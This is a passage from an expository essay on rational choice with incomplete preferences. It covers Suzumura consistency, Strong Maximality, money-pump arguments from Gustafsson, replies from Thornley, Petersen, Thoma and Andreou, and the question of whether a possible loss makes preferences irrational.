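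Bradley recommends replacing transitivity with a condition that Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if they contain no cycle of weak preferences in which at least one preference is strict. In symbols, if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then it isn't the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁. The teacher's ranking satisfies this condition, but preferring law to music, music to teaching, and teaching to law violates it. The coffee drinker who is indifferent between each cup and the next but prefers the first to the last also violates it.

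Suzumura proved that we can extend preferences to a complete and transitive ranking if and only if they satisfy his condition, Suzumura consistency. Part of Jeffrey's weaker requirement is that we could fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without violating transitivity, so the agent's preferences must be Suzumura consistent to meet it.

Suzumura consistency also gives critics of completeness a better version of the small-improvement argument. The graduate prefers neither A+ to B nor B to A. If her preferences were complete, it would follow that B ≽ A+ and A ≽ B. Together with her preference for A+ over A, this gives B ≽ A+ ≻ A ≽ B, a cycle that Suzumura consistency rules out. So if her preferences are Suzumura consistent, they must have a gap. This version of the argument doesn't require full transitivity, although the gap might now be between A+ and B instead of between A and B.

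### Strong Maximality

Bradley thinks maximality is too permissive when preferences aren't transitive. Suppose the teacher has one prize to award, ranks Ann above Bob, ranks Bob and Carol equally, and ranks nobody above Ann or Carol. Maximality then permits giving the prize to Ann or Carol, but not to Bob. Bradley says that if someone is indifferent between two available options, either both should be permissible or neither should.

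Bradley therefore proposes a rule called Strong Maximality, which an agent can apply in steps:

1. Remove every option to which you strictly prefer an available alternative.
2. Remove every option that you regard with indifference to one you have removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to remove, and choose from what is left.

The teacher removes Bob because of Ann, then Carol because of Bob, and gives Ann the prize.

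Whether the three rules always leave an agent with something to choose from a finite list depends on its preferences:

| Rule | Condition for always leaving at least one option |
|---|---|
| Choose an optimal option | Preferences are complete and have no cycles of strict preference |
| Choose a maximal option | Preferences have no cycles of strict preference |
| Follow Strong Maximality | Preferences are Suzumura consistent |

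Strong Maximality has awkward consequences. If Ann and Carol were the only candidates, the teacher could give the prize to either, but adding Bob, who can't win, rules out Carol too. Bradley acknowledges that under this rule an option can be permissible on each of the shorter lists but impermissible on the combined list.

The rule also performs badly for the coffee drinker. It removes the last cup because the first is better, then the cup next to it, and so on until no cups are left. Bradley can reply that the drinker's preferences aren't Suzumura consistent, but the drinker doesn't need to repair them to get a decent cup of coffee. Maximality is more sensible here, because under it the drinker takes one of the cups with the least sugar.

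Strong Maximality doesn't help with the graduate's problem. When preferences are transitive, as hers are, it permits the same choices as maximality. If she can't randomise, it still permits A, B and C.

### How much optimising is left?

Much of what we normally call optimising doesn't require complete preferences. The graduate can look for more jobs, find out what they would be like, and reject D. If she thinks of tossing a coin, she can reject C too. A more capable reasoner might do all this faster and with more options.

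But the graduate gets no guidance about which of the remaining options to choose. An agent with complete preferences can also be left with several options, but only if it is indifferent between them. She can't dismiss the choice as unimportant, because each of her utility functions assigns very different values to A and B.

Her preferences are also less useful for predicting what she'll do. We can use them to predict that she won't take D, but not whether she'll become a solicitor or a clarinettist. Bradley says that preferences can explain why a person didn't choose some options, but typically not why she chose a particular one. To explain her choice, we may need to know how the options were presented to her, which stood out, or what social norms applied.

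Incompleteness isn't strictly orthogonal to optimisation, because the number of gaps in an agent's preferences affects how much optimising it can do. If an agent loses some of its strict preferences but its options stay the same, the set of maximal options may grow but can't shrink. In the extreme case, the graduate would have no preference between any two jobs, so every job would be maximal and she would have no basis for ruling any of them out. Manzini and Mariotti's conditions for rational preference allow even this case.

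## Can incomplete preferences force an agent into a sure loss?

Suppose the graduate trades the better-paid legal job (A+) for the clarinettist's job (B), and then trades B for the original legal job (A). She never trades a job for one she likes less, but she ends up back in the legal job, earning a pound less. Some defenders of completeness think that losses like this show that her preferences are irrational.

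A loss is little evidence of irrationality if the agent couldn't foresee it, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. Gustafsson therefore assumes that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance and keeps the same preferences throughout. The agent can then use backward induction, working out what she would do at the last offer, using that prediction to decide what she would do at the one before it, and so on back to the first.

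Foresight protects her from simple money pumps, but if her preferences form a cycle, it doesn't protect her from all of them. Suppose she has a legal job and prefers law to music, music to teaching, and teaching to law. A recruiter will make her up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She can pay the recruiter £1 to go away, and keep the legal job.
2. She can swap the legal job for a musical one.
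3. She can swap the legal job for a teaching one.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers teaching to law. Refusing the second would therefore make her a teacher, and she prefers music to teaching, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore make her a musician. If she still prefers law to music when law costs her a pound, she accepts the first offer and pays the recruiter, although she could have kept her job for nothing by refusing all three. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump. It is a forcing money pump, because her preferences require her to pay. It is much less clear that anyone can build a forcing money pump for someone whose preferences are merely incomplete.

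### The Single-Souring Money Pump

Ruth Chang described the simplest candidate for such a loss in 1997. The graduate has the legal job, A, and the recruiter offers to swap it for the clarinettist's job, B. If she accepts, the recruiter will then offer to swap B for A−, the legal job minus a £1 fee. She prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of the other two.

She might accept the first offer, since she doesn't prefer A to B. She might then accept the second, since she doesn't prefer B to A−. If she accepts both, she ends up with the job she started with and one pound less.

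But her preferences don't require her to accept either offer. She could keep A, or take B and stop there, so the money pump is non-forcing. It is also a poor way for the recruiter to make money, because the recruiter may only end up swapping one job for the other, in which case the graduate hasn't lost anything by her own standards.

Gustafsson thinks that a rational agent with a gap would refuse the first offer. His argument supposes, for the time being, that there is nothing irrational about her preferences or beliefs:

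1. If she swaps A for B and then B for A−, her two choices taken together are irrational, because she knew about both offers and could have kept A.
2. If her two choices together are irrational, at least one of them is irrational.
3. Swapping B for A− isn't irrational. By then she can no longer have A, and she doesn't prefer B to A−.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the irrational choice is the first one.
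5. Whether the first choice is irrational can't depend on what she actually does afterwards.
6. So swapping A for B is irrational even if she would have stopped at B.

The conclusion is a precautionary rule that an agent should take an option if refusing it would lead to a choice between a soured version of it and something she doesn't prefer to the soured version. Gustafsson also gives a shorter argument, which he considers slightly less conclusive. Swapping A for B has no possible advantage, since she prefers neither B nor A− to A, but it has a possible disadvantage, since she might end up with A−.

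If he is right, the graduate keeps A and the recruiter gets nothing.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson builds a forcing money pump that exploits her precaution. The recruiter now makes up to four offers, again stopping when she accepts one. A−− is the legal job minus £2, and B− is the clarinettist's job minus £1. She prefers A to A−, A− to A−−, and B to B−, but she has a gap between either musical option and any legal one.

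| Choice | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | A− | Node 2 |
| Node 2 | A−− | Node 3 |
| Node 3 | B | Node 4 |
| Node 4 | B− | She keeps A |

She can keep A for free by refusing every offer. To see what she does if she follows the rule of precaution, we have to start at the end:

- At node 4, she has a gap between A and B−, so she might take either.
- At node 3, she can have B, or refuse it and end up with A or B−. She doesn't prefer A to B, and B− is worse than B. Precaution requires her to take B.
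- At node 2, the choice is therefore between A−− and B. She has a gap between them, so she might take either.
- At node 1, she can have A−, or refuse it and end up with A−− or B. She doesn't prefer B to A−, and A−− is worse than A−. Precaution requires her to take A−.

She accepts the first offer and pays a pound for the job she already had. Gustafsson adds that if her preferences don't change with small differences in money, the recruiter could extend the series backwards until she pays a large sum at the start.

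Backward induction is controversial when it involves asking what a rational person would do after an irrational choice, since somebody who has just been irrational may not expect to be rational next time. Gustafsson avoids this problem with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the graduate could reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. Refusing B at node 3 would then violate precaution, so she couldn't have reached node 4 without an irrational choice. Now suppose she could reach only nodes 2 and 3 without one. She would take B at node 3, so refusing A− at node 1 would violate precaution, and she couldn't have reached node 2 without an irrational choice. If she could reach only node 2, she would take A−− there although she could have had A−, so refusing A− would again violate precaution. It is therefore irrational for her to refuse the first offer.

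### What the argument assumes

The loss doesn't follow from the graduate's preferences alone. The argument has ten assumptions and depends mostly on the first four in this table.

| Assumption | Content | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Tree Separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options she can still reach | Leaves her free to take B− at node 4 |
| Rational Decomposition | If her preferences and beliefs aren't irrational but a series of her choices is, one of those choices is irrational | Puts the blame on a single choice |
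| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what she actually does later | Makes precaution a general rule |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other | Supplies soured versions of both jobs |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | If she knows what offers are coming, it is irrational to pass up an option and then take a soured version of it | Starts the argument for precaution |
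| Unexploitability | It is irrational knowingly to pay an exploiter for what she could have kept for free | Makes the final loss a sign of irrationality |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some souring of at least one option | Distinguishes gaps from indifference |
| Limited backward induction | She uses foresight at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice | Links the four nodes |
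| Possibility | She could face these four offers | Rules out money pumps that nobody could run |
| Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that would force her to be irrational in some possible situation are never rational | Takes us from one possible loss to a general norm |

The fourth assumption is harder for critics of completeness to reject than it may seem. Gustafsson argues that if two options are so hard to compare that making one slightly worse doesn't settle the comparison, making the other slightly worse shouldn't settle it either. Those who represent gaps by a family of utility functions have a further reason to accept the assumption, because the functions still rank the jobs differently when either job is made worse by a small enough amount. One possible exception is a gap between existing and never having existed, because it's hard to see how never existing could become slightly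 worse. Gustafsson sets such cases aside because nobody faces them as outcomes of their own decisions.

Future-Choice Independence is more open to dispute, and Gustafsson once held a view that conflicts with it. In 2016, he argued that accepting B in the Single-Souring Money Pump is irrational if the graduate goes on to accept A−, but not if she stops at B. This view implies that a person can sometimes learn only afterwards whether her choice was rational, which he now finds implausible. On his earlier view, the graduate could refuse B at node 3 without being irrational, provided she then kept A, and the argument couldn't force her to accept A− at node 1.

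He argues for Rational Decomposition on the grounds that people act at particular moments. If each of the graduate's choices were rational but the series weren't, the requirement could not have guided her away from the loss at any moment. If we say that it guides her at the last choice, when she is about to complete the irrational series, then that choice is irrational and Rational Decomposition is still true. We then have to give up separability, since the last choice would be irrational only because of an option that is no longer available.

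### Predicting your own choices

The rule of precaution seems too strict for someone who knows what she will do. Suppose the graduate always chooses music when she has a preferential gap between music and law. At the first offer in the Single-Souring Money Pump, she is then certain that she would stop at B. Ordinary backward induction therefore allows her to choose either A or B, but the rule of precaution still forbids B.

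Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumptions about the agent's predictions, so it should be just as good when she is certain. He suspects we doubt it only because we think she would be irrational to abandon her usual tie-breaker at the second offer, a view that would conflict with separability.

But we can doubt step 1 for another reason. Suppose she knows what offers are coming and has excellent grounds for expecting to stop at B. She accepts the first offer, then surprises herself by accepting A−. According to step 1, her two choices together are irrational. It seems at least as natural to say that she made a reasonable choice based on a reasonable prediction that turned out to be false.

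The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested a case of this kind as a counterexample to Rational Decomposition. His agent is undecided between two rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. The first ranking favours swapping A for B and the second favours swapping B for A−, but both rank A above A−, so making both swaps is a mistake on either ranking. Gustafsson objected that an agent with foresight wouldn't consider each swap in isolation, and Rabinowicz replied by supposing that the agent confidently but falsely expects to stop at B. Gustafsson again answers that the irrationality of the series doesn't guide the agent at any moment. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that the series is irrational although each choice is fine, but it doesn't address the view that the series isn't irrational at all.

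If precaution didn't apply, and the graduate could predict her own choices, she would lose a pound in the four-node Precaution Money Pump only if she broke ties inconsistently in certain ways. If she always breaks ties in favour of law, she expects to keep A at node 4, so she refuses the first three offers and keeps A. If she always breaks them in favour of music, she expects to take B at node 3, so she refuses the first two offers and becomes a clarinettist. But if, for example, she would choose law at node 2 and music at node 4, she expects to take B at node 3 and A−− at node 2, so she pays a pound at node 1 to avoid paying two.

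### Thornley's policy

Elliott Thornley replies to the money pump by proposing that an agent should never choose an option if it strictly prefers something it has already turned down. This policy doesn't require the graduate to have a standing tie-breaker in favour of law or music.

Suppose the graduate follows this policy and refuses the first offer. At node 2, the policy rules out A−−, because she has already turned down A−, which she prefers to A−−. She goes on to node 3, where she can take B or refuse it. If she refuses, the policy rules out B− at node 4, because she has turned down B, which she prefers to B−, so she keeps A. She therefore ends up with A or B and has paid nobody.

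The policy can't rule out A− at node 1, because she hasn't yet turned anything down, so she still needs a reason to refuse it. Once she can count on herself to follow the policy, she knows that refusing will lead to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better. Gustafsson's own rule, that she should avoid a possible disadvantage with no possible advantage, now gives her a reason to refuse.

Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to change its preferences or act against them, given three conditions:

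- Its strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance what trades it will face.
- It can use backward induction.

His proof considers an agent that can take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. Suppose the agent goes on and the policy then forces it to act against a preference. This could happen if it prefers X to Y, so that the policy rules out Y, but also prefers Y to Z, the only option left. By transitivity, it prefers X to Z. It would then have known from the start that going on could only lead to something worse than X, and it wouldn't have gone on. This contradicts the supposition that it went on, so the policy never puts the agent in this position.

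The proof extends to longer lists. Suppose the agent has arrived at a finite set of options, and at least one of them, X, is no worse than anything it has turned down. Starting from X, the agent can keep moving to options it prefers until it reaches one, Y, that it prefers no other option to. If it preferred something it had turned down to Y, then by transitivity it would also prefer that thing to X, which it doesn't. So the policy allows Y, and the agent prefers no available option to Y.

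A person with a gap in her preferences can follow Thornley's policy without acting against any of them, but the graduate cannot if her preferences form a cycle. In the Upfront Money Pump, she could keep her pound by refusing all three offers. But by the third offer she would have turned down music, which she prefers to teaching, so the policy would require her to refuse teaching and stay in law, even though she prefers teaching to law.

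The policy can also fail when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the graduate turns down the better-paid legal job, A+, because she expects to become a clarinettist. The orchestra then folds, leaving her to choose between the original legal job and unemployment. She prefers A+ to both, so the policy forbids both, although she should obviously take the job. Thornley can say that a loss due to ignorance needn't mean her preferences are defective, but a policy for everyday use would need an exception for such cases.

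### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns the same idea into a general rule and proves several theorems about it. Petersen wrote it in reply to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with preferential gaps pursue strictly dominated strategies. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can't compel it to accept a sure loss, as an exploitable agent's do in a forcing money pump. An agent is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. An agent that is both is invulnerable.

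Under the rule, which Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent compares whole plans instead of single options. It may follow a plan from a given node if the plan meets two conditions:

- The plan is strongly maximal there, in Bradley's sense, compared with the other plans still available.
- No other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy at an earlier node.

At node 1 of the Precaution Money Pump, the graduate's plans can lead to A, A−, A−−, B or B−. Only the plans that lead to A or B are strongly maximal, so she refuses the first offer without a separate rule of precaution. If she reaches node 4, both remaining plans meet the first condition. But the plan that ends in B− wasn't acceptable earlier, when she could still have had B. The plan that ends in A was, so she keeps A.

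Petersen's results depend on how the agent treats its own future choices. In the simplest case, the agent is myopic, meaning it doesn't look ahead. If its preferences are Suzumura consistent and it applies ordinary Strong Maximality at each step, it is unexploitable under certainty. This is compatible with Gustafsson's result because the two use "forcing" differently. Petersen counts a money pump as forcing only if the agent's preferences leave it no alternative along the way. In the Precaution Money Pump, the graduate's preferences don't settle the choices at nodes 2 and 4, so Gustafsson adds the rule of precaution to get a definite result.

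A myopic agent may still stumble into the loss in the Single-Souring Money Pump, so it isn't opportunistic. For agents that look ahead, Petersen considers three ways of choosing:

| How the agent chooses | Result with Dynamic Strong Maximality |
|---|---|
| Naive: it picks the best available plan, starts on it, and reconsiders at every node | It ends up with a strongly maximal outcome under certainty. Its plans also stay consistent under uncertainty if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
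| Sophisticated: it uses backward induction | The same holds under certainty, and its plans stay consistent under uncertainty even if the chance of an event does depend on its later plans |
| Resolute: it picks a plan and sticks to it | It never carries out a plan that was worse from an earlier point of view, simply because of how this way of choosing works |

The restriction on naive agents is fairly mild. The chance that an orchestra keeps its funding usually doesn't depend on whether the graduate plans to stay once the money arrives. It might if the funder could predict her plans well and funded only orchestras whose players would stay. Sophisticated agents can handle these cases too.

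Backward induction isn't enough by itself when several options are acceptable at some point, because the agent can't predict a single choice there. Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz in which the agent splits the problem into versions, each assuming a different choice at that point, solves each version, and takes the best solution. With ordinary Strong Maximality, this procedure doesn't guarantee that a Suzumura-consistent agent is opportunistic, because backward induction compares options a few at a time and can accept an option that Strong Maximality would reject if all the options were compared together. Dynamic Strong Maximality solves this by taking earlier comparisons into account.

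The theorems cover decision trees with finitely many nodes. The results under uncertainty also assume that the agent's preferences are stable and that it values a risky plan by averaging over the plan's possible outcomes. For simplicity, Petersen gives the agent precise probabilities, so the gaps in its preferences come from what it wants, not what it believes.

Petersen's agents may also do badly when they don't know which choices lie ahead. Suppose the graduate takes A at once, thinking her only alternative is to wait for B. If waiting would have let her choose between B and A+, she has missed a better legal job. Petersen points out that someone with complete preferences who was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so we should blame the graduate's ignorance rather than her incomplete preferences.

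The theorems show that an agent can have gaps, choose sensibly over time, and never act against its preferences. They don't show that every agent with gaps will choose in this way, or that one which didn't would be irrational. (Whether an agent that did would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete is a separate question.)

### Is a rejected option a sunk cost?

Gustafsson thinks rules like Thornley's and Petersen's give the past too much influence. At node 4, the graduate can have A or B−. She turned down B at node 3, and nothing she does now can bring it back. He regards the loss of B as a sunk cost, like money already spent on a theatre ticket. If she doesn't prefer A to B−, he sees nothing irrational about taking B−.

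His book doesn't discuss Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule by name, but it has a chapter against resolute choice, the general idea that an agent can avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan. He distinguishes six versions:

| Approach | How the agent sticks to its plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to | Choosing against your overall preference is irrational |
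| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it must give up its preferences to avoid a loss, they were irrational |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to depart from the plan | Adopting a plan doesn't remove the ability to abandon it |
| Second-Order | It has a further preference for being steadfast | This preference belongs among its ordinary overall preferences |
| Fine-Grained | It treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Caring about this for its own sake is irrational |
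| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | If it has no preference, departing from the plan isn't irrational |

He also objects that the Revision and Constraint Approaches give the graduate an option that the original series of offers didn't include, which is to change her preferences or restrict her own later choices. If we added that option to the series with a penalty so large that she wouldn't want to use it, she would face the original problem again.

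The Fine-Grained Approach would help a person who cares about the options she has turned down. Gustafsson blocks this defence by limiting what she may rationally care about, which a Humean won't accept. But even a Humean can't use the approach to defend everyone with incomplete preferences, since many of them don't care about the options they have rejected.

The objections to the first five approaches don't apply to Thornley's and Petersen's rules. Under these rules, the graduate keeps her preferences, never acts against them, remains free to do otherwise, and needn't care about consistency for its own sake. The rules most resemble the Conservative Approach, although Thornley's refers to the options the graduate has turned down rather than a plan she has adopted. Gustafsson grants that the Conservative Approach would defeat the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required it, but he denies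 that it does.

Suppose the graduate planned from the beginning to keep A. Gustafsson asks why she didn't plan to end up with B− instead. She didn't prefer A to B−, so her reason was presumably that she could have had B, which is better than B−. At node 4, she can no longer have B, so that reason no longer applies. He says that taking B− would make her earlier refusal of B look foolish, but that this doesn't affect whether she is rational now.

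### What defenders of planning can say

The comparison with sunk costs is weaker than it looks. A man who sits through a dull play because he paid for his ticket acts against his present preference, which is to leave. The graduate doesn't prefer B− to A, so if she turns down B− because she already refused B, she gives up nothing that she prefers.

Gustafsson could agree and still say that this makes the policy harmless but not compulsory. The agent may then also ignore it, and his rule of precaution takes into account everything she may do. Defenders of planning therefore need to explain why ignoring the policy would be a mistake, or why the rule shouldn't count options she is sure she won't take.

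One explanation is that the policy serves her preferences. Because she can rely on herself not to take B− after refusing B, she can safely refuse A− at the start and keep her pound. Gustafsson considers a similar rationale for following a plan that an agent has come to dislike. He replies that it may be compelling when the agent adopts the plan but not later, because the plan no longer achieves the agent's ends once the agent prefers to depart from it. That reply doesn't work here, because at node 4 keeping A still serves the graduate's ends as well as anything else she can do. But the rationale doesn't quite show that she must keep A, since by then the policy can't benefit her any further.

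Another explanation is that a person's choices should make sense together. She refused B when the only other possibilities were A and B−. Keeping A makes sense of that refusal, while taking B− means she gave up a job for a worse version of the same job. People who think rationality can require attitudes to fit together over time may well think it can require this of choices too. Gustafsson objects that a requirement has to guide us when we act, but this one can, because at node 4 she knows what she has refused and can easily avoid taking something worse.

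Defenders of planning can also point out that Gustafsson gives history some weight. He thinks it's irrational to make both swaps in the Single-Souring Money Pump, even though each looks fine by itself, because the graduate could have kept A. If a lost opportunity can make the pair of choices irrational, it isn't obvious why it can't make the second choice irrational. He answers that she should regret the first choice, since that is when she turned down A, which she prefers to the A− she ended up with. At the second, she turned down only B, which she doesn't prefer to A−. He is right about what she turned down, but after the first choice she could still have avoided the loss by keeping B. The second choice removed that option, and regretting it for that reason doesn't seem confused.

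### Accepting or rejecting separability

Someone who accepts separability has to say that the graduate may take B− at node 4, although she has just refused B. They can then treat Thornley's policy as a sensible habit at most, not as a requirement of rationality. But they needn't conclude that rationality requires completeness. They could say that a reasonable but mistaken prediction about herself can excuse her when she takes a worse version of an option she gave up. They could say, as Gustafsson once did, that her later choices affect whether an earlier one was rational. Or they could say that a series of choices can lead to a loss even though each one is rational. A defender of incomplete preferences who accepts separability and rejects all three replies would have to dispute one of the less contested assumptions.

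Someone who rejects separability has to accept that two people with the same preferences and the same remaining options may face different requirements. If the graduate reaches node 4 after refusing B, she must keep A, but a friend with the same preferences who never had the chance to take B may choose A or B−. Someone who rejects separability must also explain how much history counts. It would be strange if a job the graduate turned down ten years ago, in a different economy, still restricted what she may accept today.

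Rejecting separability completely would also make it harder to criticise cyclical preferences. If a plan can bind people who would prefer to abandon it, the graduate with the cycle can resolve to refuse all the recruiter's offers and keep both her job and her pound. Critics of completeness who still want to criticise cycles can reject only part of separability. They can say that when someone prefers one of the remaining options to all the others, she should take it whatever happened earlier, and that history matters only when her preferences leave the choice open. On this view, the recruiter can still exploit the cycle, because the graduate would take the teaching job if she reached the third offer. But her history can rule out B− at node 4 of the Precaution Money Pump, because she doesn't prefer it to A.

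## Does a possible loss make the preferences irrational?

Suppose some series of offers would make anyone with a preferential gap pay for a job she could have kept for free. The graduate may still never meet a recruiter who makes those offers, since recruiters rarely charge candidates. If she never does, it isn't obvious that she should care about the possible loss, or that it should count against her preferences.

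### Is the repair worth a pound?

On the instrumental view, changing your preferences is an action like any other, and you should do it only if it serves what you already want. This view allows an agent to leave a flaw in its preferences alone, as the second commenter on LessWrong said.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the graduate will meet a recruiter who can take £100 from her. Her expected loss is 10p. If filling the gap would cost her £1 in time and worry, she would be paying a pound to save ten pence. More generally, if p is the probability of the loss, L is its size and c is the cost of the repair, the repair is worth making only if pL > c. With a £100 loss and a £1 repair, the chance would have to be greater than 1 in 100. (Someone who hates risk might pay more than this, as people do when they buy insurance.)

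The answer can change with the circumstances. If the recruiter could keep making offers until she had paid £1 million, her expected loss would rise to £1,000, even if the chance of meeting him stayed at 1 in 1,000. That chance also depends on whether other agents are around. *Agency and Coherence*, a discussion of how selection shapes agents, points out that such traps arise only at random in lifeless surroundings, while coherent agents will actively exploit incoherent ones.

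Filling the gap also has to be better than the other ways of avoiding the loss. The graduate could instead follow Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If following it would burden her less than forming a preference between law and music, she has no reason to fill the gap, even when the recruiter has arrived.

### No rational luck

Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter how likely the loss is. According to his Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, if a combination of preferences would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, that combination is irrational in every possible situation.

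The principle rests on the idea that there is no rational luck. Suppose the graduate has a twin with exactly the same preferences, and the recruiter calls on only the graduate. If only the graduate counted as irrational, it would be because she happened to meet the recruiter. In 1976, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed the similar question of whether luck can affect how much moral blame a person deserves.

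Gustafsson uses this idea to answer several critics:

- Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may think it unlikely that she will ever face a money pump.
- Derek Parfit objects that cyclic preferences may also have good effects.
- John Halstead objects that bad practical results needn't be a sign of irrationality.

Gustafsson replies that paying an exploiter is a sign of irrationality, whether the payment is a penny or a million pounds. He says he isn't claiming that coherent preferences are useful, or that incoherent ones are likely to do any harm.

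He is right that whether something is a flaw is a separate question from whether it is worth repairing. Suppose the graduate has contradictory beliefs about a distant galaxy. They may never do her any harm, and she may have better things to do than sort them out, but they would still contradict each other, even if a donor paid her to keep them.

But the idea that there is no rational luck doesn't by itself refute the instrumental answer. Suppose a man declines to pay £1 to insure a £100 bicycle against a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft. If somebody steals it, he has been unlucky, but his decision was no less rational than that of a neighbour who made the same choice and kept his bicycle. Likewise, if the twins have the same evidence about recruiters, they have the same reason to leave their preferences alone, whichever of them the recruiter visits.

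Gustafsson can reply that the man didn't know about the thief, whereas the graduate knows exactly what offers are coming and pays anyway. But Gustafsson grants that the first choice in the Upfront Money Pump, where someone with cyclic preferences pays to keep her own job, seems rational given her preferences. He is criticising those preferences, not the choice. An instrumentalist who rejects his argument has to deny that it is always irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free.

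The principle is also demanding for Gustafsson himself, because a single bad case is enough to rule out a set of preferences. Some critics say that even agents who satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory can be exploited through an infinite series of offers. If they were right, his principle would imply that nobody's preferences are rational. He answers that such agents avoid exploitation if they use foresight.

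### Which preferences should she serve?

If paying the recruiter is a failure by the agent's own standards, we need to know which of her preferences it fails to serve. In *Instrumental rationality without separability*, Thoma (2018) argues that the usual arguments give two incompatible answers. She challenges separability, the requirement behind the Independence axiom that what you would get in one event shouldn't affect how you compare your options in another.

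Thoma's example is Frieda, who has a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. There are 100 lottery tickets, and Frieda faces two choices:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, safer | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
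| Second choice, riskier | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Like many people, Frieda takes the certain million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Within each choice, the options differ only on the last eleven tickets, and on those tickets the two choices are identical. Separability therefore requires her to choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

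Now suppose Frieda makes the second choice only after learning that the winning ticket is one of the last eleven. She can have $1 million for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and she would take the million. Before the draw, though, she prefers the riskier option. If she foresees that she will take the million, she will pay a small fee in advance to commit herself to the risk. She could have had the same lottery without the fee by waiting and then taking the risk.

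Thoma distinguishes two standards for judging Frieda:

- Open prospects: at each moment, she should do well by her preferences among the prospects still open to her.
- Initial prospects: she should do well by her preferences among the prospects that were open at the start.

Open prospects supports the demand that Frieda follow backward induction, but it gives us no reason to criticise her for taking the certain million when the time comes. Initial prospects supports the demand that she end up with what she would have chosen at the outset. But it also implies that she should take the risk even after she has come to prefer the certain million, so she shouldn't follow backward induction. An argument that relies on both demands is inconsistent about what her ends are.

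Gustafsson asks why we can't accept both standards. If Frieda has to violate one of them, he says, then she is irrational, which is what the argument was supposed to show. The standards never conflict for people who satisfy expected utility theory. Thoma had considered combining them and thinks that Frieda would then have to find a compromise, not change her preferences to remove the conflict. That seems right if the standards describe her ends. Someone who wants both a quiet life and a famous one also has to compromise, and we don't usually call her irrational.

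Thoma also considers a third standard, on which only the agent's attitudes to outcomes matter. Suppose the Cookie Monster cares only about how many cookies it eats. It can keep 40 cookies or trade them for a coin toss that could win it 100. Either choice seems instrumentally rational, so its ends don't settle how much risk it should take. If the same is true of Frieda, paying the fee is a mistake, since it leaves her worse off whatever happens. But she can avoid the mistake by taking the risk even though she will later prefer not to, without having to change her other preferences.

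Thoma's distinction helps with completeness, though she isn't discussing it. If the graduate can count on herself to follow Thornley's policy, she can get through the Precaution Money Pump without losing a pound or acting against a preference, so she satisfies both standards. If her preferences formed a cycle, the standards would conflict in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson's reply to Thoma is therefore more useful against cycles than against gaps, for which he still needs his rule of precaution.

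### Restraint instead of repair

Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Choosing Well* (2023) that difficult choices can give even rational people disorderly preferences, and that rationality is compatible with a good deal of this disorder. She thinks that to avoid bad results we need to show restraint in how we act on our preferences over time, but needn't make the preferences themselves orderly.

Her main example is the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer. A man wears an electric device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't confidently tell neighbouring settings apart, so he prefers each setting to the one below it. But setting 1,000 is excruciating, and he would rather be at 0 with no money.

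Andreou thinks these cyclic preferences can be rational. She says the man also sorts his options into categories, such as terrible, good and great, and that he shouldn't end up in a lower category than necessary. He should therefore stop somewhere in the highest category, even though he will prefer the next higher setting. Andreou describes this restraint as "settling on a dispreferred option".

Andreou applies a different principle to money pumps, under which it is irrational to make a series of choices that leads to an option just like another you could have had, except worse in one respect you care about. This rules out ending up with the legal job minus a pound when the graduate could have had it at full pay, but it doesn't rule out the gap in the graduate's preferences. Andreou's chapter *Disorderly Preferences* extends her defence of cyclic preferences to incomplete ones. The defence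 looks easier for incomplete preferences, because the graduate can avoid the loss without choosing anything she likes less, whereas the self-torturer has to stop at a setting he likes less than the next one.

Defenders of the standard theory deny that the self-torturer's preferences are rational. Budolfson (2024) sets out their reply in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Each extra $10,000 is worth less to the man than the one before, while the pain keeps mounting, so at some point the added pain of another step must outweigh the money. If he is rational, he won't prefer that step. But Budolfson notes that if the man were at the best setting and had only one choice left, it might still seem reasonable to take $10,000 for an increase in pain he could hardly notice.

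Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, agrees with much of Andreou's analysis but doubts that it needs the categories. She argues that once we allow rationality to constrain whole series of choices, a rule that mentions only preferences can replace the categories. Option Y covers option X if the agent prefers Y both to X and to every available option to which she prefers X. The rule is that an agent should not foreseeably end up with an option that another option covers.

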